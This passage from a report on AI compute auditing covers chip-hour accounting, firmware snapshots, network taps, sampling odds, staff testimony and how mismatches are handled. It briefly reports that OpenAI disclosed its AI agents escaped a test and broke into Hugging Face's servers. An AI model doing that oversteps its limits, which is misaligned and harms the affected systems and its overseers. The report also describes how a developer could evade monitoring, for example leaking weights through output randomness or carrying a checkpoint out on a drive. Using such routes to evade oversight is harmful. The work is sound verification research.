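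The whole device has to be wiped at once, or the developer could move files from one disk to another ahead of the wipe. Neighboring machines have to be wiped at the same time too if the auditor cannot watch the connections between them, and even network switches have some memory. Before the wipe, the auditor should collect any logs and remnants still needed as evidence, since a successful wipe destroys those too.

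The method works best on a known machine whose job has a definite end, such as a contractor's server or a computer that an evaluator used to test secret weights. For 17-A, it could clear the machines that served customers. It would not cover the backup in another region or the engineer's portable drive, which the auditor could test only after learning that they exist.

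## Looking for models and data that were not declared

An inventory can describe every listed model accurately and still leave one out. To check for omissions, auditors have to examine what a hidden model would have involved, such as chips, network traffic and the people who worked on it.

Outsiders cannot fill the gap by studying public models, because the strongest models are no longer public and outsiders cannot query them. The November 2026 Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They say that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

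A developer may disclose a model it hasn't released. For example, an Anthropic mathematician has publicly presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from a research version of Claude. But an auditor can't learn from such an announcement how many other models the company has.

### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that they could not have found a secret weapons program by checking declared material more carefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had long concentrated on the material that each country declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program during the agency's inspections.

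The IAEA has since treated whether a country's declaration is correct and whether it is complete as separate questions. A 1997 model agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples. For a country without the protocol, the agency normally concludes only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. To conclude that *all* nuclear material did, it requires the protocol to be in force and a wider evaluation.

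Baker and colleagues use the same two terms for AI. They split completeness into two tasks, accounting for all large-scale work on known chips and showing that no large group of chips is missing from the list. A developer with something to hide would exploit whichever check is weaker, so the chance of detection is roughly that of the weaker check.

They focus on large-scale use of chips, which is harder to audit afterward than plutonium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium years later, but computing leaves no trace unless it was recorded.

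### Accounting for chip time

The accounting itself is simple. The auditor lists the chips, works out how many hours they could have run, and subtracts declared work and idle time. The auditor then asks what the developer could have trained in the remaining hours.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and the audit covers 90 days. The developer declares 19.4 million chip-hours of work and 1.5 million idle:

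available: 10,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 21.6 million chip-hours  
unexplained: 21.6 − 19.4 − 1.5 = 0.7 million chip-hours

If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, the unexplained time is enough for:

0.7 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁴ operations

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the training computation of OpenAI's GPT-3 as about 3.1 × 10²³ operations and that of Google's PaLM as 2.6 × 10²⁴. The unexplained hours could therefore have trained a model with three times the computation used for GPT-3, but they would cover less than 3 percent of the computation used for Llama 3.1 405B. The auditor can rule out a hidden run of that size on these chips in this quarter. A developer could still spread a large run over several quarters, so the auditor should add up the unexplained hours over time.

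The result depends on the accuracy of the figures used. Purchase records and serial numbers help establish how many chips there are, and power meters can show when they were idle. The declared hours are harder to check, because replaying part of a run can confirm the run's result without showing that it needed as many hours as the developer says. If the developer overstated its hours by 4 percent, it would hide 0.78 million chip-hours, more than the visible remainder.

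The auditor therefore has to estimate how long the declared work should have taken and how much power it should have used. Baker and colleagues list how to make these estimates as an unsolved research problem. They also warn that chips and algorithms keep improving, so the same amount of unexplained chip time is enough to train a more capable model every year. An auditor who accepts a 3 percent gap between estimated and actual use today may need a smaller one later.

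### Small jobs and copied files

Fine-tuning can take so little computing that it disappears in the rounding. At six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations  
4.2 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 105,000 seconds, or 29 chip-hours

That is about one part in 740,000 of the quarter's total. No power meter or scheduler record is accurate enough for an auditor to detect such a small amount by subtracting declared use from the total. The fine-tuned model could still behave very differently from its parent. Lineage tests could connect the two models, but only if the auditor finds the new one.

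Chip accounting cannot detect copied files. Shavit accepts that once somebody has trained a model, others can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. An auditor looking for a copied model or a pirated dataset needs other evidence, such as access logs, network records and testimony.

### Snapshots taken on the chips

Subtraction shows the auditor how much chip time is unaccounted for, but not what the chips were doing in that time. Shavit proposes having the chips record this. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) would pause the chip and copy the part of the model in its memory to the developer's storage. The firmware would keep a hash of the copy on the chip or send the hash to a server that the auditor trusts. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew them in advance could swap in other weights just before the snapshot.

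The developer would also keep a training transcript for every run and have to show which run produced each snapshot. A snapshot from a hidden run would match none of the declared transcripts. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, check serial numbers to confirm that the developer still had those chips, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

The sample can be small. In the example, 0.7 million chip-hours is the full 90 days of 324 chips. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, nearly all 324 would hold evidence of the hidden run. The chance that 70 randomly chosen chips include at least one of them is:

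1 − (1 − 324 ÷ 10,000)⁷⁰ ≈ 90 percent

Spreading the run over all 10,000 chips would not help the developer. The run would last only 70 hours, but about a quarter of the chips would hold a snapshot from it. Inspecting eight chips would give the auditor the same 90 percent chance of finding one.

Shavit also estimates how many inspectors a worldwide system covering ten million chips would need. They would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of finding any training run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number needed grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips. The estimate assumes that somebody has tracked each chip since it left the factory, which Shavit thinks is practical because only a few companies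 make advanced chips.

The firmware is a bigger obstacle. When Shavit wrote, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the scheme needs. Nobody had a reliable way to tell model training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt from the snapshots. The guarantee would cover only chips the developer had agreed to monitor. The auditor also has to trust the chipmaker, which writes the firmware.

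### Recording the traffic

An alternative is to leave the chips alone and record what passes through the cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a network tap on every link between an AI data center and the outside world. Each tap hashes all the data that crosses its link and sends the auditor only the hashes, while the developer keeps the data. Later the auditor picks some hashes, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result.

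This is evidence of completeness because the developer does not choose what goes into the record. The tap hashes the traffic of an undeclared job along with everything else. If the auditor happens to pick one of those hashes, the developer has to explain it or fail the test.

Each side also needs to know that the other has not rigged the equipment. The design uses optical splitters, simple glass parts that divide the light in a fiber, to give the developer a copy of everything the auditor receives, so the developer can confirm that only hashes are leaving. A further stage removes spare fields from the data packets and evens out their timing, since either could carry a hidden message.

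For a data center with 100,000 chips, the developer would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost. They assume the worst case, in which the chips run at full capacity and every token travels in its own packet, so the cost could be far lower. However, the estimate doesn't include backup copies.

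The taps do not record traffic between chips inside the building, so a hidden training run could leave no record. The design is meant to stop anyone from getting the results out unnoticed. Using the hidden model from elsewhere or sending a 2 TB checkpoint to another site would create traffic that the developer had to explain. Carrying the checkpoint out on a drive would not create any, so the design relies on guards and cameras for that case, which it does not cover itself.

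The designers worry most about the small random variation in a model's answers, which a developer could use to carry information. They estimate that 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak up to 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage, because the auditor would know what each answer should have been. The designers have not built the device, but they have simulated it in software. The simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a single data center link often carries 100 gigabits. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

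### Capturing everything and auditing a sample

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fits these taps into a larger system for rival states. The system's principle is to commit to everything as it happens and check random samples later. The developer also writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which job. When the auditor challenges some of the hashes, the corresponding data goes to an isolated room in the developer's facility, where computers rebuild the files, compare them with the manifest and rerun the work.

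Those computers would come from at least three sources, one trusted by the developer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. The computers would have to agree before any result leaves the room. Cankaya prefers this to a single shared machine because arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

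The number of checks depends on how small a violation the auditor wants to find:

| Random checks | Chance of finding a 1% violation | Chance of finding a 0.1% violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost certain | 95% |

If every record covers the same amount of chip time, a developer that passes 3,000 checks is unlikely to have hidden more than 0.1 percent of the quarter's available time. In the 10,000-chip example, that is 21,600 chip-hours, or about 3 × 10²² operations, which is about eight times the compute used to train OPEN-1B. The checks could therefore miss the training of a small model but not that of a frontier model. Stored records also let the auditor re-examine old traffic with better software, and a developer hiding something would have to guess what that software might find.

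The draft aims for a system that costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, using parts that suppliers already sell. Nobody has yet built the system, so the real figures are unknown. Cankaya leaves many questions to specialists. Much of a data center's traffic is unrelated to running models, and it is unclear how much of that traffic a developer could reproduce exactly. Other open questions are how to install and power the taps securely, how much covert computing would matter, and whether a developer could fool the AI tools that would read the records. Memory wipes could supplement the taps by clearing any hidden data from a machine.

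### Independent layers

Baker and colleagues would not rely on any one of these sources. In their framework, each of six layers would eventually be able to check declared and undeclared work by itself, so a flaw in one would not ruin the result:

| Layer | Evidence it would add | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips' own logs of their work | Untrusted suppliers, and older chips that may need replacing |
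| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, to compare with the declared total | Estimating what the declared work should have used |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie convincingly |
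| National intelligence | Information gathered without the developer's help | Third parties cannot easily check it |

The six layers are designed to detect activity on thousands of chips over several months, so even together they are not meant to find a small fine-tuning job. Until the technical layers are ready, an auditor has to rely mainly on people and ordinary business records.

### Staff and conflicting documents

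Staff can reveal things that no chip records, such as a copied dataset or the code name of an unlisted model. A large hidden project is also harder to keep secret than a small one. Suppose that each person who knows about it has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year. With five people, the chance of at least one report is about 5 percent. With 200, it is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

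In reality colleagues influence each other, and if they all share the same fear or loyalty, the chance could be far lower.

An auditor can learn more from several separate interviews than from one meeting with the developer's lawyers. For example, the auditor can ask the research, storage and scheduling teams to each list the year's large training runs. A run that appears on only two of the three lists deserves a follow-up question. Documents can also conflict. A budget request may include storage for a model that the inventory omits, or a power contract may cover more chips than the developer has declared.

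Testimony can also be vague or wrong. The people who spoke to Mills described models that outsiders cannot query, but the story does not identify those models or give their number. An auditor could cite this testimony when asking for a fuller inventory, but it would not prove that an existing inventory is false.

Staff will speak to auditors only if they think it is safe, and a dispute at OpenAI has put in doubt whether it is. In July 2026 the company disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers, and it asked METR, an independent nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. OpenAI dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a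 program manager on the safety team. The dismissals became public on October 1.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it calls a breach of trust. It also says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not disclosed the details.

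The researchers reject this account. Korbak says the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers deny leaking concerns about a new model to the press and say they fear OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

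Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss somebody who mishandles confidential information, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to remove an inconvenient witness. Even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. An audit contract can reduce the uncertainty by naming the people who may speak to the auditor, stating what they may share, and requiring the developer to notify the auditor before replacing them.

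Whistleblower protection is a separate safeguard that covers people the developer did not choose as contacts. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law. An incomplete inventory in a private audit might not qualify as either, so the audit contract should provide its own confidential reporting channel.

### When a mismatch may be a fault or a lie

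Some figures will eventually disagree, and the auditor will have to decide why. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A hash mismatch could result from deliberate deception, a memory error or a bug in the checking software. The checks will deter nobody if the developer can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but if the auditor treats every malfunction as cheating, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement.

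Faults could account for some of the missing chip-hours. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, the developer with 10,000 chips would have about 430 in its 90 days. If each interruption stopped a 1,000-chip job for an hour, and the developer forgot to count those hours as idle, they would account for 430,000 of the missing 700,000 chip-hours. The other 270,000 would be enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than training GPT-3 took.

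To tell the two apart, both sides should test the system before relying on it and record how often harmless errors occur. They should also agree in advance on what happens after a mismatch. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly costly steps, which in this example might look like this:

1. The auditor asks for an explanation, and the developer supplies its failure records.
2. The auditor investigates the hours that remain, comparing power, storage and scheduler records for the chips concerned.
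3. The developer accepts more intrusive checks on those chips only, such as a full replay of their recorded work.
4. The developer pauses the chips until the two sides have resolved the question.
5. The developer pays a partial penalty, even though nobody has proved a violation.

In Cankaya's design, a developer that cannot produce the data behind a hash fails without an investigation, because it had agreed to keep that data. A replay that gives a different result is more ambiguous, since the recorded software settings may simply be wrong. Cankaya leaves the details of the investigation open, partly because they are a political choice.

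The steps also have to cover a developer's refusal to cooperate. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency could not tell how much plutonium was missing, so it asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board reported the country to the United Nations Security Council for failing to comply with its safeguards agreement. The board did not have to prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium, because refusing the inspection was itself a breach. An audit contract can also make refusal a breach, so that a developer cannot end an investigation by declining to answer.
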